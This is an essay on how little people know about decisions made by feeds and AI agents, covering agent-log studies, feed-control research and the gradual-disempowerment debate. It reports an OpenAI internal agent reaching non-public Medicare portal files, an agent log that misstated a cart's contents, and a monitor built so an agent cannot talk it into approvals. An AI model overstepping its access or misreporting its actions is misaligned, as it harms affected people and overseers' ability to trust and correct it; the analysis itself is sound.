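Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested the records that agents keep of their actions. They ran three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and lists its steps as it works. In the first study, participants worked on several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. Another was to order a pizza. One participant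 added two side dishes and believed the log when it listed three items in the cart, although the cart contained only two.

Participants found the logs long and repetitive, especially after they had been doing something else. One described coming back to an AI tool and thinking, "oh, wait a second, what actually happened?"

The researchers then designed a better display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People using it found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate overall. When they missed an error, they were more confident than users of the old display that the agent was right. In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed "reasonable". Apparently, a clear account of sensible steps can reassure people even if one of the steps went wrong.

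Users also misunderstand what assistants remember. Some assistants carry information from one conversation to the next, but in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), an interview study, many people thought that a chatbot forgot everything when a conversation ended. Some opened a new chat to make it start afresh, and others said they did not understand its memory at all. A user who mentioned her sister's divorce while looking for a hotel might not expect it to affect a later answer about something else.

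Users' knowledge of what an assistant remembers about them would be fairly easy to test, because their answers could be checked against the stored data. Users in the EU can request a copy of this data, as the Uber drivers did with their records. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) used copies that ChatGPT users had donated to study what the system stored. Researchers could ask such users to write down what they think ChatGPT remembers before they open the file.

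### What OpenAI and the Australian government knew

An organisation can also lose track of what its agents do. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was an internal one, without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents released in the Australian parliament:

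| Date (Australian time) | Days since access | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | 54 | By this date, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | 84 | The agency's staff noticed the email |
| 15 September | 88 | They confirmed that the portal had a weakness |

The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email, and the public learned of it on 24 September. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had not detected the access. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend" and that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

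OpenAI had the records of this run, but its security team identified the incident only in a later review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company therefore went up to 54 days without knowing what its agent had done. After finding out, it took about another month to inform the agency by email. The email went unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox for security tip-offs from the public.

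### Whether fuller records solve the problem

Defenders of AI agents can reply that people have never known everything their assistants did. A human travel agent doesn't write down every hotel she considered or everyone she gave a client's phone number to, and she may forget within a week. A software agent can record every page it opened and every form it sent. The Medicare case partly supports this argument, because OpenAI found the access weeks later by reviewing old runs, whereas a human researcher who opened the same files and kept quiet might never have been caught.

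A detailed log is most useful to someone who already suspects a problem. Ellen can search it for the payment if the hotel charges her twice, but she has little reason to open it if nothing seems wrong. If the log has 400 steps and each takes her ten seconds to read, reading them all would take about 67 minutes, probably longer than booking the hotel herself. If she reads only 20 steps at random, she has a 5% chance of seeing the one where the agent kept access to her email.

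A summary takes seconds to read, but the agent usually writes it. Anthropic saw a similar risk in relying on an agent's own account when it built the automatic check for Claude Code. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, to keep the agent from persuading it to approve something dangerous. A user who reads only the final summary sees the agent's explanation but not its actions. Human assistants also report on their own work, and people trust these assistants partly because they have known them for years and can question them.

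A product could make the log quicker to read by listing only the few kinds of action that matter most, such as payments, personal data sent to others, and permissions still active. Ordinary software could compile this list from the recorded actions, without relying on the agent's description. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that users also need to know what the agent looked for and failed to find, and which sources it never consulted. A list of actions would not cover these well.

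Ellen can check some of what the agent did without reading the log. The hotel's confirmation gives the cancellation terms, her bank statement shows the charge, and her email settings list the programs that still have access to her account. She would still know nothing about the 51 hotels whose pages the agent never opened.

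## Whether awareness changes what people do

If Ellen sees in her email settings that the booking agent still has access to her account, she can revoke that access so the agent can no longer read her messages. People who discuss awareness often assume that all knowledge of algorithms works this way. They combine three separate claims: that people who know about an algorithm act differently, that acting gives them control over it, and that knowing about it protects them from its influence. The evidence for these claims mostly concerns feeds, and it is much stronger for changes in behaviour than for protection.

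### How people act once they know

Most participants in Eslami and colleagues' study reported using Facebook differently months after learning about its filter. In *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online*, Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues (2020) observed behavior directly as they led 35 Facebook users through their settings. Thirty-three (94%) changed at least one setting. Twenty removed an interest that Facebook had inferred for advertisers, mostly because it was wrong.

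The 94% figure reflects what people did when a researcher opened each page and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Before the tour, about 35% had changed a setting found only on the advertising page, while 86% had unfollowed somebody. Some had forgotten doing so, including one who was surprised to find their own mother on the list.

People who know about an algorithm often try to influence it without changing its settings, as the Uber drivers did with dispatch. *Teachable Agents for End User Empowerment in Personalized Feed Curation* describes users who "teach" a feed through their clicks. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) report that some users rewatch a video on purpose to signal interest. Others scroll quickly past what they don't want.

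Such efforts can lapse even when people still know what they want. Barua and colleagues gave 15 people a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that let them list what they wanted to see more or less of. Over ten days, people who received prompts as they watched refined their lists 11.5 times on average. Those who had to remember to do it themselves averaged 0.14 times, equivalent to one change among seven people. Some forgot the extension existed. The prompted group's feeds also had more videos they wanted (49% against 20%), largely because the software kept adjusting the feed for them.

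### Why people who know may do nothing

People who have never changed their advertising settings may not know the settings exist, may know and not mind the adverts, or may object but believe that nothing they do will make a difference. *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation* (Draper and Turow, 2019) calls the third case digital resignation, where people want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. Draper and Turow consider this a reasonable response to how little an individual can do, and argue that companies encourage it, for example through jargon in their privacy policies.

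Resignation seems to be common. In *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), a national survey of about 1,500 Americans by Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 58% wanted control over what marketers could learn about them but had come to accept that they had little. People who knew more about marketers' practices were more likely to give up data for a discount in a realistic scenario. The Pew Research Center's 2018 survey similarly found that many Facebook users thought ordinary users had little control over the feed, and that many had never tried to influence it, though these were not necessarily the same people.

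A company can't tell from unchanged settings how many of its customers are unaware of tracking, content with it or resigned to it. To separate these groups, a survey would have to ask what people know, whether they object, and whether they think any action would work. Telling resigned customers more about tracking would probably do little for them, because they would still have no control they believe works.

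Some people don't look for a setting because they wrongly think it doesn't exist. Hsu and colleagues asked 36 people to find six Facebook settings, and two people each refused to look for one that did exist. One thought Facebook would never let users turn off adverts based on their profiles, because adverts were how its founder made money. The other thought nobody could delete an account.

### Whether the controls give control

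People can use a control only if they know it exists, can find it, and understand what it does. Hsu and colleagues showed 75 people online a list of 35 Facebook settings, 24 real and 11 invented, and asked which existed. Participants got 23 right on average, one fewer than if they had said all 35 existed.

To separate knowledge from a habit of saying yes, the researchers calculated each person's Matthews correlation coefficient:

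MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of real settings that the person said existed, and FP is the number of invented settings that they said existed. TN is the number of invented settings that they said did not exist, and FN is the number of real settings that they said did not exist. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives about 0. The average was 0.285, and 51% of participants did no better than chance. Some of them probably knew a little, because with only 35 questions, chance is an unlikely explanation only for scores above around 0.3. Those who spent more time on Facebook were more confident but no more accurate.

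Some people misunderstood the settings they found. When Hsu and colleagues asked participants to delete their accounts permanently, ten chose "deactivate", which only suspends an account, and eight of them thought it would delete the account. During the tour, eight people believed that turning off personalised adverts would reduce the number of adverts.

Even people who understand a button's label may not get what it seems to offer. Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, tested YouTube's feedback buttons for Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, with data from 22,722 volunteers. The volunteers installed an extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. Mozilla assigned them at random to five groups. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube a different kind of feedback. In the fifth it sent nothing, which showed how often YouTube would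 have recommended similar videos anyway. Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed* gives the results:

| Feedback sent | Unwanted recommendations prevented | Left out of every 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 57 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 71 |
| Dislike | 12% | 88 |
| Not interested | 11% | 89 |

YouTube objected that its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics. Someone who rejects one football video may still want to see others, so part of the problem may be that users and YouTube disagree about what the "Not interested" button is for. But users who press it can't see how YouTube interprets it.

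A later study, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024), found a much larger effect for the same button. Liu, Wu and Resnick had automated accounts watch many videos on one topic and then try to remove it from their recommendations. Clicking "Not interested" on recommended videos removed 88% of the topic from the home page on average, but did little to the suggestions beside a video that was playing. These accounts clicked repeatedly and had no other interests, while Mozilla's volunteers kept watching whatever they liked. The button may therefore work for persistent users but do little for those who press it occasionally. Many users never press it, and according to *The Ranking Effect*, 44% of YouTube users surveyed by Liu and colleagues did not know that it was meant to influence recommendations.

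Users can't easily run such tests, and they may be content with a control that does nothing. In Vaccaro and colleagues' *The Illusion of Control* (2018), people were more satisfied with a feed that had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When a control behaved unexpectedly, they often blamed themselves.

This placebo effect now looks smaller than it did. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 762 US adults browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had an identical slider that showed random posts, and others had no slider. In the original study, the fake slider had raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. In the new study, the largest average difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points. Fewer than a third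 of those with a slider used it, and using the fake one raised the estimated chance of feeling in control only from 8% to 12%. The researchers suspect that the original slider was useful even when it was fake, because participants otherwise saw only ten posts. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, in which having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it actually improved their chances.

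The 2025 results still suggest that user satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a control works, because the working slider did hardly better than the fake one. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a similar problem in a study by Loecherbach, who let users adjust how varied their feeds were. Users' impressions of that variety did not correlate with the actual variety. The same review mentions that highlighting the items a change of setting would add or remove could help. *PILOT* (2025) tested a system for building one's own feed on the social network Bluesky, and people's experience likewise depended on whether they could see what the system had recorded and verify its effects.

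### Whether knowing protects people from influence

*The Ranking Effect* tested whether a post's position affects how often people choose it, and whether they are aware of the effect. In August 2025, 585 US Reddit users each saw three screenshots of ten posts from the site's page of popular posts, and picked one to three posts from each screenshot that they wanted to read more about. The researchers rotated the order so that the same post appeared at the top, middle and bottom for different participants. If position made no difference, a post should have been chosen equally often wherever it appeared.

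The odds of a participant selecting a post were about 40% lower in positions six to ten than at the top. Participants chose the top post 36% of the time and a post in the lower half 23% of the time, calculated by dividing the published counts by the 1,755 screenshots viewed. Yet when the researchers asked them to tick every factor behind their choices, 94% ticked the post's content and 4.6% ticked its position.

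These participants were not simply wrong. At the lower half's rate, the top posts would still have received about 411 of their 628 selections, so content could account for roughly two-thirds of them. Position made the difference in the remaining third. It may have done so by affecting which posts people looked at properly, and then nobody would have experienced it as a reason. It had no detectable effect on how relevant, trustworthy or well made people thought a post was. (A list that a human editor had ordered might have had the same effect, so this is evidence about ranking in general, not only about algorithms.)

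In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) tested whether warnings reduce the influence of biased search rankings. They ranked results to favour one election candidate and measured how far participants' voting preferences shifted. The shift was 39% without a warning, 22% with an alert that the ranking was biased, and 14% with a more detailed alert. Only alternating the results between the candidates removed the shift completely.

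The alerts reduced the influence considerably, but they warned people that a specific ranking was biased while they were using it. Someone who only knows that search engines rank their results gets no such warning. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* already believed that feeds promote whatever people engage with, but still engaged with low-quality posts that they did not endorse. The study can't show how common this is, because the researchers excluded the four people who had no gap between their stated and revealed preferences. It also cites work by Pyle and colleagues in which even technical experts found it hard to resist the influence of algorithms.

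### When not knowing is reasonable

If knowing about a feed helps people so little, they may be right not to learn about it. Ellen takes the pills her pharmacist gives her and drives over bridges without understanding the engineers' calculations. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that relying on experts in this way can be more rational than thinking for oneself.

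She also has limited time. Looking into a system is worth her while only if

p × b > c

where p is the chance of finding something she can improve, b is the benefit if she does, and c is the cost of looking. Suppose that studying her feed settings would take 30 minutes, with a one in ten chance of finding a change that saves her two hours of unwanted videos. The expected benefit is 12 minutes, so she should leave the settings alone.

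Many users also like what they get. In the 2020 study, Hsu and colleagues found that people most often left a setting unchanged because it wasn't bothering them.

The comparison with the pharmacist holds only where there are similar safeguards. A regulator licenses her and can inspect her work. She gains nothing by handing out the wrong pills, and a patient who falls ill may well trace the mistake back to her. The spam filter has roughly similar safeguards. Ellen's email provider wants her inbox to be usable, its engineers can test the filter, and she can check the junk folder herself, so she loses little by not knowing how the filter works.

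Her feed is a weaker case, because Facebook profits from her attention and she seldom finds out what she missed, although most of what she misses is trivial. Undisclosed profiling is weaker still. In the Dutch SyRI case, even the judges could not examine the model. A benefits agency has some reason to avoid false alarms, because they waste its investigators' time, but it doesn't bear the harm they do to claimants. A person the software wrongly flagged might never find out, so the error might never be discovered.

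The argument from scarce attention also has a gap, because Ellen needs some idea of p and b before she can decide that looking isn't worth it. She can make a rough guess about a feed she knows exists, but her brother can't decide to ignore a fraud profile he has never heard of. Telling him about it would take one sentence in a letter, whereas understanding how it works might take days. Scarce attention is a good reason to leave inspecting such systems to auditors and researchers, but it doesn't justify keeping them secret.

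People's satisfaction with an algorithm is some evidence that it works well when they can judge the result. If Ellen enjoys her feed, that counts in its favour even if she is wrong about how it works, though she can't tell whether she would have preferred the posts it left out. If she is satisfied with how a company handled her job application, that is no evidence that the hiring program that ranked her 212th works well, because she never saw the ranking and may believe that a recruiter read her application.

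## What present unawareness implies about future delegation to AI

The evidence about feeds, loans and benefit checks is sometimes used to forecast what will happen as people hand more decisions to AI. The argument runs as follows:

1. Many people do not know which decisions software already makes for them or about them.
2. They do not know because they never see the alternatives, because companies switch the software on by default, and because they get little feedback when it makes a mistake.
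3. These causes will also apply to AI assistants and agents.
4. People's awareness will not catch up as they hand over more decisions.

Therefore, people will not know how much they have delegated to AI.

### Which unawareness counts as evidence

Plenty of people don't know that software has scored or profiled them, but much of this evidence has little to do with delegation. A refused borrower has delegated nothing, so her ignorance of the lender's program doesn't show that she would lose track of an assistant of her own. (The lender's directors may not know how closely their staff follow the program's score, which would be a better example, but researchers have mostly surveyed borrowers.)

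Feeds and agents are closer to future delegation to AI, but there is less evidence about them. Most social media users now seem to know that software filters their feeds, but hardly any studies have measured whether they know how much it decides. Studies of agents have mainly tested whether people catch mistakes, and few if any have asked people to recall what an agent did.

It is doubtful that a default nobody noticed counts as delegation, because delegating means giving someone authority to decide. Before Facebook introduced its News Feed, users who wanted to know what their friends were doing had to choose whose page to visit. The feed took over much of that choice. It is odd to say that a user who never realised this handed the choice to Facebook.

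People can delegate a particular decision without knowing it, as long as they knowingly gave a broader instruction that covers it. For example, a couple who ask a wedding planner to "sort out the tables" have delegated the choice of napkins, even if they never thought about napkins.

The safer conclusion is that people will not know how many decisions software makes in their affairs, whether or not they delegated those decisions. Whether they delegated them still matters in practice, because the couple can take back their instruction, while a Facebook user who discovers an unwanted default may find no setting that turns it off.

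### Whether agents will be as hard to notice

In the Illinois study of Facebook users, everyone who could see how far their posts reached knew about the filter. This gives some support to the claim that people are unaware of algorithms because they can't see what the algorithms do. But people may also be unaware of a system because they don't care about it. If so, they might watch an agent that spends their money much more closely than a feed that hides a cousin's holiday photos.

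Unlike feeds, agents are usually something people ask for, and they can keep logs that the user can open. Both differences should help people notice the decisions made for them.

One request can cover many decisions, however. Suppose Ellen tells her AI assistant in March to keep her household bills low. By December it has changed her phone contract, switched her electricity supplier, cancelled a magazine subscription and given her address to six companies. She remembers the instruction, but she may not know that the assistant is still acting on it.

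Companies can also add AI to products that people already use. In February 2026, 60% of US adults told the Pew Research Center that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 30% said they did not, and 10% were not sure. A search engine can show a summary to someone who wanted only links. An email service could add an agent that answers routine messages, and a customer who clicked past the announcement would have an agent she never asked for. Pew's results for household devices are more encouraging. After a short explanation of what an AI doorbell does, only 4% of people with a doorbell were unsure whether theirs was one, though nobody checked the answers.

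Even a user who remembers every request may lose track, because the agent makes further decisions within each task:

decisions = requests × decisions per request

If Ellen makes 100 requests a year and each involves five decisions, her agent makes 500 decisions. If better agents let her hand over longer tasks with 50 decisions each, the total rises to 5,000, but she still has only 100 requests to remember. The number of requests falls from 20% of the number of decisions to 2%. Many of the 5,000 decisions would be trivial, such as which web page to open first, so the total exaggerates her loss of awareness.

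The causes of present unawareness apply only partly to delegation to AI agents. People will mostly know that they are using an agent, at least when they asked for one. They are much less likely to know what it decided along the way or which old instructions it is still following.

### Whether awareness is catching up

Americans have heard far more about AI than they had a few years ago. The Pew Research Center has repeated two questions since 2022:

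| Share of US adults who | Dec 2022 | Aug 2024 | June 2025 | Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| have heard or read "a lot" about AI | 26% | 40% | 47% | 48% |
| have heard or read nothing at all about it | 15% | 6% | 5% | 3% |
| think they interact with AI at least several times a day | 28% | 27% | 31% | 36% |

Through 2025, Pew explained AI in a sentence before asking people what they had heard about it. It dropped the explanation in 2026, so that year's figure is not quite comparable with the earlier ones, but nearly all of the rise came before then.

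This is evidence against the forecast, though having heard of AI is not the same as recognising it. The share who had heard a lot about AI rose by 22 percentage points, while the share who thought they interacted with it several times a day rose by eight. Part of that smaller rise may come from chatbot use. In August 2024, 33% of adults had ever used a chatbot, and by February 2026, 49% said they used them. Someone who now uses a chatbot every morning could report more contact with AI without being any more aware of it in her feed or spam filter.

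Only 16% of adults used chatbots several times a day or more in 2026, so if people answered consistently, at least 20% of adults were counting AI other than chatbots when they reported interacting with AI that often.

Surveys by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, come closer to measuring recognition because they cover particular uses of algorithms. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of Germans who knew the term "algorithm" rose from 72% to 81%. Knowledge of the uses included in both surveys rose by more than ten percentage points on average. By 2022, 69% knew that algorithms were used for personalised advertising, and 66% knew that they were used for spelling and grammar checks. These figures cover only Germany, and in an earlier EU-wide survey by the foundation, knowledge differed considerably between the six most populous member states.

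Yet the share of Germans who thought algorithms had a strong or very strong influence on their own lives rose only from 27% to 29%. When the question was about "artificial intelligence", only 14% thought so. The rest weren't necessarily mistaken. A retired teacher could know that software checks spelling and picks adverts and reasonably conclude that neither has much influence on her. But she could also have learned about each use from the news without connecting it to herself.

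The gains were uneven too. The share who knew little or nothing about the term "algorithm" fell from 31% to 17% among the most educated Germans, but only from 75% to 68% among the least educated. All these figures are self-reported, and the German surveys ended in the year ChatGPT came out.

Awareness can also improve while the number of unrecognised decisions grows. If software makes N kinds of decision in a person's life and she recognises a share r of them, the number she misses is

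N × (1 − r)

Suppose Ellen recognises 10 of 20 kinds of algorithmic decision today. In five years there are 40 kinds, and she recognises 28. Her share has risen from 50% to 70%, which would count as progress in any survey, but she now misses 12 kinds, up from 10. With that rise in her share, the number she misses falls only if the total number of kinds grows by less than two-thirds (0.5 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 1.67).

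Pew and the Bertelsmann Stiftung measure something like r, but without a matching series for N, their figures can't show whether awareness is catching up. Feeds are a hopeful precedent, because people probably did learn over a decade that feeds are filtered. But that was only one kind of system, and people would have to learn faster if agents take on new kinds of task every year.

### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

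*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that delegation to AI could lead humanity to lose control of its future through many small changes, without any AI system seizing power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and thinking. A government that relies on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them fairly content. If AI did most of the work and paid for the state, that reason would weaken. AI could also give the state more influence over what citizens read and believe, which would make it harder for them to organise and resist. Humans would eventually be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" (Kulveit et al., quoted in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, 2026). Kulveit and colleagues expect this loss of influence to be permanent and think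 it could plausibly lead to extinction. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

People could watch their influence shrink and still be unable to stop it, so this argument doesn't depend on their being unaware. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the name of a king who has no say in how the government spends it. Earlier kings knew that Parliament was taking their powers, and Charles I was beheaded after fighting a war over it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar possibility for humanity, in which "formal authority could persist while effective influence disappeared".

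The same paper treats disempowerment as permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of regaining their influence. Awareness matters more here, since people who don't notice a loss won't try to reverse it while they still can. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises this problem for armed forces, where human control might decline in steps so subtle that nobody notices before commanders have given up their authority. It suggests that tracking human control over time might reveal the decline early, once researchers have agreed on exactly what to look for.

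*Who's in Charge?* (2026) connects the large scenario to individual users. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents working alone. Those teams could win if they are faster, even if their output fits human values less well, and more of the economy would then run on such output. The paper distinguishes a person's disempowerment from deference. Someone who knowingly takes an assistant's advice about her pension has deferred to it, and she may be better off.

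Critics doubt that everyone could lose power this way. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes its author calls very rough, argues that the convincing versions of this scenario either need AI that doesn't do what people want or end with a small group in control. Even if nobody earned wages, some people would still own companies and land, and AI could invest for them. The author's personal guess is that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is roughly a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Even so, losing power to a few hundred owners would still be bad for most people.

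The critic's other main objection is that presidents and company heads would have truthful AI advisers to warn them when they were about to lose control. Only a few leaders would then need to agree to stop. The critic also argues that the problem would develop slowly enough for people to study it and respond.

Defenders of the paper reply that a warning is no use to a leader who can't act on it without losing to a competitor. Suppose one company tells its AI to make the company as powerful as possible, and a rival gives the same instruction but adds the condition that its managers must stay in charge. If the condition slows the rival down, the first company wins, although its managers no longer run it. Critics answer that real competition seldom destroys everyone but the winner, so the more cautious company might well survive with a smaller market share.

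Leaders might also prefer not to hear the warning. The critical notes describe a scenario in which most people choose assistants that play down the loss of human control, because the truth would reflect badly on what they are doing. These people would be unaware partly by choice, so more information would help only if they stopped avoiding it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The forecast about awareness does not depend on that assumption. Even if AI stopped improving tomorrow, people could keep connecting today's agents to their email, bank accounts and calendars, and lose track of what they had connected.

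### When a faithful agent has an uninformed principal

An AI system is *intent-aligned* if it tries to do what its principal wants. Many people who worry about AI hope to build such systems. An intent-aligned agent would not secretly favour a sponsor or pursue goals of its own, which would remove some of the dangers described above, but its principal might still not know what it was doing for her.

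Suppose Ellen tells her assistant in January to keep her weekends free so that she can help with her sister's wedding. The wedding takes place in June, and in October the assistant is still declining invitations on her behalf. It would stop at once if she told it to, but she doesn't realise that her instruction is still in force, so she doesn't revise or withdraw it. She thinks her friends have stopped inviting her, much like the Facebook users who thought that friends whose posts they didn't see had stopped posting.

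One could reasonably object that this assistant isn't intent-aligned, because a faithful one would have asked Ellen in July whether she still wanted her weekends free. Designers should aim for assistants that do this, but it requires more than obedience. The assistant would have to infer that the reason for the instruction had passed and that Ellen didn't know about the invitations.

The AI would also have to decide what to tell her. If it makes 3,000 small decisions a year and each takes ten seconds to read about, a full account would take her more than eight hours. It could report the 60 most important in ten minutes, but then she has also delegated the choice of what she hears about.

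She could check that choice by asking to see 20 randomly selected unreported decisions. If she would not have wanted to know about any of them, she can be about 95% confident that decisions she would want to know about make up less than 14% of the rest. That could still be some 400 decisions, so she would need a much larger sample to be reassured, or repeated small ones over several years.

The companies would also have to cooperate. A firm that earns a commission when its agent renews subscriptions has little reason to make the agent ask users whether they still want them. And if someone uses five assistants from five companies, each company could report accurately on its own assistant's decisions and the user would still not know the total. To know how much they have delegated, people need to be able to add up decisions across products, which requires companies to report them in a common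 form.

Some researchers think the answer is *corrigibility*, which broadly means that an AI system lets people correct it or shut it down. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* claims that corrigibility would solve this sort of problem, but only in one particular sense, and others use the word very differently. A narrow version wouldn't help Ellen, whose assistant already accepts every correction she gives it. She needs a version that also makes sure she knows when there is something to correct. The article itself describes people who "voluntarily grant" AI more and more power, but its author knows of no good solution.

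*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether handing over decisions is bad. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing to let a well-aligned AI decide could be a serious mistake. This may be right, and Ellen can reasonably ignore most of what a good assistant does. But a reason to delegate decisions is not a reason to be unaware of what she has delegated. Her assistant was right to guard her weekends in the spring, but she needed to know about it in the autumn, when her wishes had changed.

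### A study that could test the forecast

Researchers could test much of this forecast by asking people once a year how many decisions their AI assistants made for them in the past month and comparing the answers with the assistants' logs.

Researchers would first have to define what counts as a decision, since almost any task can be split into hundreds of steps. A short list would be enough: payments, bookings, messages sent in the user's name, personal data given to others, and permissions used. Participants would give their estimates before seeing their logs. They would then look through the logs and mark any decision they had not known about and would have wanted to change.

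Suppose the averages per person came out like this (all the numbers are invented):

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions in the log | 40 | 100 | 250 |
| User's estimate | 20 | 60 | 175 |
| Estimate as a share of the log | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Decisions missing from the estimate | 20 | 40 | 75 |
| Unknown decisions the user would have changed | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Awareness seems to be catching up if one looks only at the shares, but falling behind if one looks at the missing decisions, whose number nearly quadrupled. The last row should count most. In this example, people are unaware of a growing number of their agents' decisions, but this does them little harm. If that row read 4, 9 and 20 instead, the forecast would be right in the sense that matters most to users.

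An estimate can also be right by luck. A user who forgets ten real payments and imagines ten others would still get the total right. The researchers should therefore show each person one action from her log and one invented action, and ask whether her assistant did each one. The invented action would identify people who say yes to everything. If 60% recognised the real action in the first year, a sample of 1,000 people in each year would give the study an 80% chance of detecting a later change of about six percentage points.

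The sample should include new people every year, because anyone who expects the question will start keeping count. Volunteers who share their logs may be unusually careful, or unusually relaxed about privacy. The researchers could check for this by asking a random sample of users the same estimate question without requesting their logs. The study would not cover feeds or lenders, whose records are much harder to get.

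The researchers would also need to start early. In 2030 they can recover old logs if the companies have kept them, but nobody will know what a person would have estimated in 2026.
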